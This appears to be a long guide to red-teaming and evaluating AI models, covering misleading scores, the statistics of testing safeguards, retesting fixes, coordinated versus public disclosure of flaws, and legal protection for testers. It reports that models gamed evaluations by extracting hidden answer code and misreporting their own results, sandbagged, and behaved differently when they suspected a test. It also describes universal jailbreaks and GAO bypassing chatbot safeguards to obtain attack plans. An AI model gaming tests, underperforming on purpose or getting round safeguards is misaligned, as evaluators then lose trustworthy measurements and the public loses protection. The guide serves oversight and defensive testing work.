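A shared harness may favor some models over others. OpenAI suggests the open-source version of its coding agent, Codex, as one option for comparisons, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to Codex than a competitor's are. Running every model in several harnesses would help show whether this affects the results. The playbook doesn't cover how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned, and evaluators have no equivalent guide to choosing a harness for those tests.

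### Checking for misleading scores

A good set-up can still produce a misleading score. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to check samples for five problems every time they run an assessment.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. If a model declines 30 of 100 tasks and testers mark them all as failures, the score treats refusal as inability. Testers should report how many tasks the model refused and how the refusals affected the score.

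Contamination usually makes a model look stronger than it is, because the model may have seen the answers in training or may find them online during the test. Private or newly written tasks reduce the risk. Evaluators can also check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before it has tried to solve it.

A broken task may have a wrong answer key, a missing file or an unreliable tool. These faults usually lower scores, but a file of answers left in the environment by mistake can raise them. Finding them takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a full set of about 1,000 runs should in theory take a day but usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because software fails and tasks need repair.

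The remaining checks are for cheating and deliberate underperformance, which are harder to score because the evaluator has to interpret the model's behaviour.

#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the evaluator didn't intend. METR runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

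This review can greatly change the result. In spring 2026, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking, according to OpenAI's playbook.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule mattered even more. Among other shortcuts, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

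| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard those attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes rewards the wrong skill. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR had already said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, and two of the three estimates are far above that. Readers given only the 11.3-hour estimate would not have seen how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

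Reviewers can also be too trusting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice described skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The grader seemed wrong because the model's explanations sounded honest, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Reviewers should therefore check the work itself, not just the model's description of it.

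#### Deliberate underperformance

A model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid the consequences of a high score. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in Apollo's tests.

GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two of Apollo's sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. Apollo found signs of test awareness in 52% of samples from the third task, which OpenAI's playbook cites as a reason not to rely too heavily on the high score.

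Suspecting a test doesn't always help a model manipulate it. In one of Apollo's later sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 tried to work out what the evaluators wanted but was completely wrong in about 70% of samples, according to the trade publication Forkast. Its guesses could still have raised or lowered its score, and it would be hard to predict which.

Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by telling it so in some runs. In one experiment, peralice added a sentence to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate of misconduct in an obvious test may be a poor guide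 to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter, chosen at random from the kind of requests they care about, and the filter blocks every one. It may be tempting to conclude that the filter always works. But if its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 blocks in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

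(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

After about 300 attempts without a failure, testers still can't rule out a failure rate just below 1%, though the true rate may be much lower or even zero. At that rate, a million attempts of the same kind could produce up to about 10,000 failures. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives the approximate upper limit. To bring it down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean attempts.

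Even the 1% limit holds only if the attempts are independent. If the testers sent each of ten prompts 30 times, they would also have 300 attempts, but only ten independent results if the filter always treats the same prompt the same way. The upper limit would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

Determined attackers break both assumptions. They look for weak points rather than choosing requests at random, and their attempts aren't independent because they learn from each refusal, keep what nearly worked and share discoveries.

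When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them, including in long agentic tasks. They then built a harness that reapplied the technique automatically. A team that had made hundreds of failed attempts before this discovery could have reported that attacks almost never succeeded, yet the same requests would have succeeded afterwards without any change to the model.

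The 1% limit is therefore useful for assessing accidents and casual misuse if the test requests resemble real ones. For determined attackers, it is more informative to report how long a skilled team took to first succeed, what help it had, and how widely the technique worked. If the team found nothing, the report should include the hours and budget the team used and describe the attackers it was meant to imitate.

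### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Ahmad and colleagues explain that before OpenAI turns a red-teaming finding into an automated test, its staff check whether the finding breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. Without this step, the test would have no agreed right answer.

Staff use the red-teamers' prompts to generate more prompts, and a program then grades the results. For DALL-E 3, the test covered the language model that passed users' requests to the image generator. GPT-4 graded whether that model had refused a forbidden request or rewritten it to be acceptable.

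AI models can write many variations of a prompt, but people still need to design the test. A hundred rewordings of one jailbreak may test little more than the original did. In November 2026, METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

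The automated grader also needs to be checked against expert judgements. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and ten are dangerous. A grader that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2% of the 990 safe answers will flag about 29, of which only nine are dangerous. The uncorrected count would be nearly three times the true number. If experts read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, they can estimate both kinds of error.

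Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes an automated test for reward hacking. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Small differences between the leading models would be much less reliable, because repeating a scenario five times doesn't provide five independent scenarios.

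Adversarial tests don't show how often a problem arises in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each. An automated system then labelled the answers. This method reflects daily use more realistically, but OpenAI cautions that the conversations represent one period and that it can't fully reproduce their original settings. The conversations would also contain few examples of anything that users had only just begun to try.

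Repeatable tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI introduced its simulated mental-health conversations partly because newer models had reached the top scores on older tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. Old tests can still show that an update has brought back a known flaw, but finding new flaws requires new tests and, occasionally, new testers.

### Retesting a fix

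After the developer changes the model or its safeguards, someone should repeat the original attack under the recorded conditions. If the attack was unreliable, one failed attempt is weak evidence that the fix worked. For example, if the attack used to work 20% of the time and the fix did nothing, ten new attempts would still all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. It takes 14 failed attempts to bring that probability below 5%.

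The testers should then try variations, since the developer may have blocked one wording and left the underlying weakness in place. It helps to withhold some variations from the engineers until the fix is finished. If the engineers use every example to build the fix, a good result may show only that it handles those examples.

A fix can also cause new problems. A filter that blocks every question about a toxin will stop the attack, but also block questions from doctors and students. The retest should include harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, along with the automated tests for older flaws. The final check should use the version that customers will get, because a fix that works in a test environment may be missing or set up differently in the product. If another developer's model may have the same weakness, that developer will need enough of the record to run its own test.

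### Single alarming outputs and clean reports

A single alarming answer doesn't show how often the model produces it or whether the information is correct. Testers should try to reproduce the answer, have an expert check it, and find out what the user could have learned elsewhere.

A single confirmed failure is enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard never fails, and a universal jailbreak that works reliably may justify delaying a release even if every other attempt failed. Testers should therefore report a potentially severe finding immediately and mark it as unconfirmed while they check it.

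A report that finds no flaws proves little unless it describes how thoroughly the testers searched. They may have found nothing because the model is safe, but also because they had too little time, a weak harness or the wrong expertise, or because the model recognised the test. METR has said that a sharp fall in bad behaviour could make it more worried, because it is concerned about models that evade monitoring.

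A missing report doesn't show that a model passed. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and METR publishes a time horizon for a public model only when it has an estimate it is confident in. A developer that lists its outside testers should say which of them reached a conclusion.

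## Coordinated disclosure or public disclosure

Once testers have confirmed a flaw, they must decide whom to tell and when. The developer needs the details to fix it. Users, other developers and researchers may need some of those details too, but each additional reader makes misuse more likely. Software security researchers have argued about this for decades, and AI testers now use much of the same vocabulary and have many of the same disagreements.

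### The options and where they come from

| Option | What the developer gets | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private report only** | Full details at once | Nothing, unless the developer publishes | The developer can take as long as it likes |
| **Coordinated disclosure** | Full details at once | Full details after a fix or an agreed deadline | Users don't know about the flaw in the meantime, but an attacker may find it |
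| **Immediate publication** | Full details, at the same time as everyone else | Full details at once | Attackers can act before a fix exists |
| **Publication with details withheld** | Full details, before or after publication | The existence and seriousness of the flaw | Outsiders can't check the claim |

CERT/CC (2000), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates repairs to flawed software, announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Some critics thought this was too slow. The security expert Alan Paller told Government Technology that waiting "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who didn't need 45 days, but he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

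Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted deadlines after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some had never arrived. In an FAQ updated in July 2025, Project Zero (2019) reports that vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws under its deadline. Vendors can therefore usually meet a deadline, but the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement the deadline caused, and Project Zero gives no comparable percentage for the earlier period. It also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those from researchers who set no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

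Coordinated and public disclosure can also be combined. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would report a flaw and, about a week later, tell the public that it had done so, without describing the flaw. The aim was to help companies that build products from other firms' components, because a component maker may finish a patch long before those companies pass it on, and users remain exposed until they install it. Companies that build services on another firm's AI model are in a similar position.

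### Current deadlines

Project Zero changed its policy on 13 November 2026. It had previously given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they did, waited another 30 days so that users could install the patch. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the team will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not it has been fixed. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the deadline will then shrink in two steps.

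Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline it set in 2000.

| Organisation | Deadline in December 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| **CERT/CC** | 45 days, patched or not | None |
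| **Project Zero** | 90 days, patched or not | 60 days from February 2027, then 30 days from January 2028 |
| **Anthropic** | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for others |

CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Under its guidance for vendors, the 45 days start when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor, and some negotiation is possible.

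*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives three reasons for Project Zero's change. Language models help attackers find flaws faster, so someone else is more likely to discover a flaw the team has found. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which makes the 30-day wait after a patch pointless. And the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate each case. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's change also reflects the greater chance of rediscovery.

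None of these deadlines requires an AI developer to fix a jailbreak of its own model by a certain date. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* points out that Anthropic's policy covers flaws the company reports to others and excludes flaws that outside researchers report to it. OpenAI's five-stage plan of October 2026, described in Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), likewise concerns software flaws found by AI. A red-teamer who wants a deadline for a flaw in a model will usually have to propose one.

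### Why AI flaws fit the software rules badly

A programmer can often repair software by changing a few lines. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for. Adding a filter is often quicker, but the weakness stays in the model, and a variation on the attack may get past the filter. It can therefore make sense to agree on an early date for the filter and a later one for the deeper repair. CERT/CC's exception for repairs that require changes to a standard is a precedent for allowing more time.

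Model failures are also probabilistic. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use, while an easy method for getting any message through is a serious finding. Similarly, a developer's fix may only make an attack succeed less often, so the tester and the developer should agree at the start on what success rate would count as fixed.

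When a model runs on the developer's servers, one update protects every user of that service without anyone having to install a patch. But customers often can't see which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues warn that a flaw can't be reproduced after such an update, so a tester who publishes later may have only the original records as evidence.

A flaw is much harder to contain when the model's weights have been released. The developer can offer a safer version but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so an attacker can keep using the old one. Publishing an attack on such a model gives attackers a method that may work for years, and pressure on the developer won't change that. A warning is still useful to companies that run the model for customers, because they can add filters.

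Flaws that affect several vendors are more common in general-purpose models than in other software, because developers train these models in similar ways. A jailbreak found in one model may work on five others. If the tester tells only one developer and publishes once that developer has a fix, attackers can use the publication against the other five models.

### A standard report and a centre to route it

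In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from universities, AI companies, security organisations and elsewhere proposed a system for handling such flaws. Longpre and one of those co-authors, Appel, summarise the proposal in a shorter article, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that many researchers never report the flaws they find, because they fear legal trouble or don't know whom to tell, and that others tell only one developer.

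The first part of the proposal is a standard flaw report. It contains:

- the system concerned and the relevant dates and times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help recipients decide what to fix first
- for a flaw in the model's answers, statistics on how often the bad answer appears in response to relevant prompts

The statistics address failures that occur only some of the time. The item on policies is useful when a developer has already forbidden the behaviour, but less so for a failure that nobody foresaw, such as the voice imitation that red-teamers found in GPT-4o.

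The second part of the proposal covers rules for testers, including a checklist to help them do research in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Longpre and Appel also ask each developer to publish its own rules of engagement, with a safe harbour for people who follow them. The developer should accept reports on safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and let testers stay anonymous while they discuss the flaw with the engineers reproducing and fixing it. Many companies offer only an email address, which is poorly suited to this.

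The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Testers would send their reports to the centre, which would forward them to everyone who could help fix the flaw. This might include the model's developer, the suppliers of its training data, the companies that host it, the makers of apps built on it, and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to wait before making them public and handle requests for more time.

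A centre like this could solve the problem of the five uninformed developers, but only by telling more people about an unfixed flaw. Software security specialists disagree about whether this is wise. Before publishing flaws, CERT/CC shares them with anyone it trusts who can help fix them, often including vendors whose products aren't affected. Project Zero by default doesn't share its reports even with affected third parties, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

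*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports a centre that lets organisations subscribe to reports by tag. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with the name of a Llama model, and a government agency to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity. The centre would then not have to guess who is affected. But a tester may not know at first which other models share a flaw, so the tags could be incomplete. And if every subscriber received the full technique, the centre would be distributing attacks. It could instead send a short notice first and give the test cases only to organisations that run an affected type of model and agree to keep them secret until the deadline.

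### An earlier proposal and what exists now

Cattell and colleagues published their Coordinated Flaw Disclosure framework in 2024. It deals with cases in which a developer receives a tester's report but rejects it. In ordinary software disclosure, they say, the tester can then only publish the flaw and argue for recognition. This works less well for AI because many disputes concern statistics or values. A tester might show ten biased answers, and the developer might reply that they are unrepresentative.

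Their solution begins with the model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. Each developer would expand the card to state the system's intent (its purpose and expected performance) and scope (its limits and known problems). A flaw would be unexpected behaviour outside both. The tester would submit sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. If the developer rejected the report, the tester could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data the developer would not show the tester. An automated system would keep the samples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically, in case a later version of the model brought the flaw back.

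The developer writes the card, however, and a vague or narrow one would put most complaints out of scope. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent this with a "common use" clause. A purpose would come into scope once enough people used the model for it, even if the developer had never mentioned it. They do not specify how many people would be enough.

The two proposals complement each other. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the 2025 centre would get a report to the right people but would have no panel to decide whether a developer was wrong to dismiss the report. The 2024 panel could settle that dispute but wouldn't tell other developers about the flaw.

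FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, comes closest to a working version of either. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first examined 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. They found that only three let people report anonymously, and that the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only two systems had a question about whether the tester had already published the flaw or was about to, although the organisations that receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to handle first. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

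A tester using FLARE-AI first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which fields appear next, with as few as six required and as many as 30 in total. The tester can download the finished machine-readable report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The tool suggests recipients based on the affected model. Several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to FLARE-AI.

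Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default, so it avoids the most obvious form of this risk, although the recipients still have their copies. But it only delivers reports, so someone still has to persuade six competing developers to accept the same publication date, which was to be one of the centre's main jobs. The designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws the researchers had already found. They leave it to future research to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster handling.

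### The case for secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that a jailbreak often works for anyone who copies and pastes it. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed software flaws has no real effect on attackers' abilities, because it usually reveals only one part of an attack, and someone with the considerable skill needed for the rest could usually have found another way in. That argument is reasonable for software, but it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that takes no skill to use.

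Private testing can also reach parts of a system that no developer would expose publicly. In 2025 Anthropic gave the British government prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the guardrails removed, and let American and British government researchers test Claude during development. CyberScoop reports that the researchers found several prompt injection attacks and a new universal jailbreak. The public learned that these flaws existed, and Anthropic could address them without attackers receiving instructions for exploiting them.

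OpenAI handled AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5 similarly, disclosing the flaw in the system card without publishing the technique. Customers could see that the safeguards were imperfect, but attackers got little help beyond knowing that a jailbreak was possible.

In both cases, the testers had a working relationship with a developer that wanted the findings. The cases are weak evidence for secrecy when a developer ignores or disputes a report, because the testers then have no way to press for a fix. Secrecy also protects people only while attackers don't know the technique. If it is already circulating on forums, leaving it out of a report mainly keeps users from learning that it works.

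### The case for publication

Publishing a flaw can warn people who rely on a safeguard, let outsiders check the finding, and put pressure on a slow developer. A recent American investigation did much better at warning people than at the other two.

On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, released the results of covert tests on the four most widely used AI platforms. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO staff asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks in spring 2026. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform produced a detailed plan in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing a request,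 removing information or suspending the account, but GAO got around them with common techniques. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were viable.

The developers didn't know about the tests while they were taking place. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO kept the prompts and attack instructions out of its report and did not reveal which platform produced each plan. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

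GAO's disclosure worked as a warning because it showed readers that none of the four products could be relied on to refuse such requests. Since all four had failed, readers lost little by not knowing which platform produced which plan. Withholding the plans was also sensible. GAO explains that the information in them wasn't new, but that the platforms had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Publishing a finished plan would have saved an attacker those hours too. Withholding the prompts was probably less useful, since GAO had used common techniques that a determined attacker could learn elsewhere.

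The report was less useful for checking the results, because outside researchers can't repeat the tests without the prompts. GAO also tested each platform only once, so the results don't show how often the safeguards fail or which platform is safest. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models. One company told GAO that it had received more than 300 prompts, and that a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted. Both statements can be true, because an attacker needs only one way past the safeguards.

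It is also hard to tell how much pressure the report created. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. But roughly seven months had passed, and the companies update their models often, so they might have made the same changes anyway. A second round of tests with the original prompts would show whether the flaws remain, and GAO could publish that result without revealing the prompts.

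A better example of the effect of publication is from July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own test records and find the three Irregular incidents. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked. OpenAI was disclosing an incident rather than a jailbreak, so a public account could alert other developers without giving anyone a technique to copy.

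The best evidence that publication puts pressure on slow companies still comes from software. Project Zero says that one vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years of reports about the same product, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero, which favours deadlines, chose both examples. They make it plausible that AI developers would respond similarly, but retraining a model may be harder to speed up than writing a patch.

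### An example of expected exposure

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of a private repair matters. Suppose other people rediscover a flaw at a rate of 1% a day. If the tester publishes immediately, the developer repairs the flaw in 20 days, but everyone knows about it throughout. If the tester keeps it private, the repair takes longer, but users are exposed only once somebody else finds the flaw.

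The chance that someone has found it by day t is 1 − e^(−0.01t). Adding this chance up over a private repair that lasts T days gives the expected number of days of exposure:

E(T) = T − 100 × (1 − e^(−0.01T))

If the private repair takes 60 days, this is 60 − 100 × (1 − 0.549) ≈ 15 days, compared with 20 days for immediate publication, so secrecy is better. If the repair takes 120 days, it is 120 − 100 × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 50 days, and secrecy is much worse. The two options are equal when the repair takes about 71 days.

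A tester can't know on the first day how long the developer will take. This is the argument for a deadline. Suppose that the developer would take 120 days if left alone, and the tester sets a deadline of 45 days:

| What happens | Expected days of exposure |
|---|---|
| **The tester publishes immediately, and the repair takes 20 days** | 20 |
| **The tester never publishes, and the repair takes 120 days** | 50 |
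| **The developer misses the deadline, the tester publishes on day 45, and the repair takes 20 more days** | 29 |
| **The deadline persuades the developer to finish by day 45** | 9 |

The deadline gives the best result if the developer meets it and limits the damage if the developer doesn't. But the tester should be willing to extend it when a repair is nearly ready. If the repair will be ready on day 50, publishing at the deadline on day 45 leaves everyone exposed for five days and gains almost nothing. Project Zero used to allow an extra 14 days in such cases if the vendor committed to a date. A strict rule is easier to run and harder for vendors to exploit, which matters to a team that reports several new flaws each week, but a red-teamer with one serious flaw has time to make an exception.

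The result depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery. If AI tools raise it from 1% to 3% a day, the break-even point falls from about 71 days to about 45. Project Zero and Anthropic followed this reasoning when they announced shorter deadlines in November, although neither based its decision on this formula.

The example so far treats a day on which everyone knows the flaw as no worse than a day on which one other person does. For a jailbreak that is easy to copy, this understates the harm of publication. If publication attracts enough attackers to double the harm done each day, then 20 public days count as 40, and the break-even point rises to about 105 days. If it triples the harm, the point rises to about 134 days. Carrying out the threat to publish also becomes less attractive. With double the harm, publishing on day 45 does the equivalent of about 49 days of harm, barely less than the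 50 from waiting. With triple the harm, it does about 69. The deadline may still be worth setting because it encourages the developer to finish in time, but the tester needs a less dangerous response when the developer misses it.

Testers could first publish a warning without the technique. If the warning alone led the developer to fix the flaw within 20 days, the expected exposure would be only 20 − 100 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 2 days, because attackers would still have to find the flaw themselves. This estimate is optimistic, since a vague warning may put less pressure on the developer and may prompt attackers to search. But the difference between 2 days and 20 is large enough to make a warning worth trying before full publication.

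The formula also assumes that a fix ends the danger, so it doesn't apply to released weights or to dangerous instructions that remain accurate after the model has changed. In those cases, publishing the details increases exposure indefinitely.

### Deciding what to disclose

Under the procedure below, testers normally use coordinated disclosure with a deadline and publish a technique in full only in exceptional cases. The time limits are judgements based on software practice, since AI testers have no established standard. Invited testers should check before the campaign which of these steps their contract permits.

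1. Check whether it is legal to keep or send the evidence. With sexual images of children, real or artificial, even possession can be a crime. The tester shouldn't copy such material or attach it to a report, and should follow the instructions of the authority that handles it.
2. Find out whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. If so, tell the developer the same day and set a deadline in days. Google has used seven days for software flaws under active attack. Warn users promptly if there is something they can do to protect themselves.
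3. Divide the finding into the fact that the flaw exists, the technique, and any dangerous information that the model produced. The public can usually learn the first quite early. The second should normally wait for a repair, and the third may have to stay private permanently.
4. Work out who else may be affected. Send the report to every developer whose model probably has the flaw, with the same deadline for all of them. If there are too many to contact, or competitors won't agree on a date, ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
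5. Agree with each developer on what will count as a repair, including the highest acceptable success rate and who will run the retest.
6. Set the deadline in the first message. A reasonable starting point is 30 to 45 days for a new filter and 90 days for retraining. Shorten it if the flaw is easy to find, and consider a public notice within a week that a report exists.
7. If the developer repairs the flaw in time, retest it and then publish enough for other researchers to check the finding. Leave out any detail that would still work against another model.
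8. If the developer is almost finished and commits to a date, allow one extension of up to two weeks.
9. If the developer refuses, disputes the flaw or stops replying, get a second expert to confirm the finding. Then publish a warning that names the product and describes the seriousness of the flaw, and give the technique privately to a government institute or another body that can verify it.
10. Publish the technique before a repair only if attackers already know it, or if users need it to protect themselves and a warning has failed.
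11. If the weights are public, contact the companies that host the model and the people who maintain popular versions of it. Publish the warning when they have had time to add protections, and keep the technique private for as long as people still use the vulnerable copies.

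## Legal protection and rewards for uninvited testers

A researcher who buys an ordinary subscription and looks for flaws has only the rights of a customer, and customer terms usually forbid the methods red-teamers use. Uninvited testers have still made important discoveries. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many, including safeguards that fail in less widely used languages and ways to remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the developer's own API.

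### What a researcher risks

The most likely penalty is an account ban. Developers' usage policies list forbidden requests. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the account or sue. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if those projects need the same account.

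Because they fear a ban, some researchers choose milder topics, wait to see what happens to others, or share their results only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the proposal's 23 authors and their colleagues, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Breaking a company's terms of service is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), which concerns health chatbots, notes that companies may respond by closing accounts, blocking IP addresses, sending cease-and-desist letters or suing. Testing through the API avoids some of the restrictions on automated browsing, but it leaves much of the consumer product untested.

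Computer misuse law is more frightening but probably less of a threat to someone who only types prompts. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding that authorization. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes researchers who wanted to use fake profiles and automated data collection to test property websites for discrimination, but feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. In 2020 a federal court ruled in their case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people exceed their authorization when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose.

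By that reasoning, asking a chatbot forbidden questions from one's own account is unlikely to be a federal crime, but using a flaw to read another customer's conversations might be. Opening a new account after a ban is also risky, because the developer has plainly withdrawn permission.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It covers the search for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing whether a chatbot gives racist medical advice. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

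Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has supported a similar one for AI research. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the AI exemption, mainly because it thought researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. If that is right, a copyright exemption would help less than a promise from the developers.

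The newer state AI laws contain no such promise either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) covers ten bills in seven states, including four bills that had become law. None creates an offence for researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for security research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protections, infers that the bills give developers one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. It praises Connecticut for defining a cyberattack as access without authorization, so authorized tests fall outside the definition.

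British law also depends on authorisation but was written with less room for researchers. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to seek access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, with a maximum prison sentence of two years. Parliament included no defence for good-faith research. The government said in December 2025 that it wanted to add one, so testers in Britain should check whether it has. Until it does, the safest course is to get the developer's consent, because access with consent is not an offence.

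### What a safe harbour must contain

A developer's safe harbour should state that the developer *authorises* good-faith testing. A promise not to sue is weaker because it leaves open whether the access was lawful and doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Even authorisation can't bind outsiders, such as a customer whose data the tester exposed.

Legal protection should cover tests for harmful, biased or unreliable answers as well as security flaws, and its terms should specify whether testers may automate their prompts or try to bypass filters. The terms should be equally precise about which systems are covered, because a developer that permits attacks on its own browsing agent still can't authorize that agent to attack somebody else's website.

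Testers also need to know the rules for good-faith testing before they begin. Sensible rules would require them to avoid other people's data, stop once they have proved the flaw, report it, and never demand money for keeping quiet. HackerOne argues that protection should apply by default, even before a tester submits a report or accepts any terms. It also argues that a company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith or withdraw protection after a disagreement.

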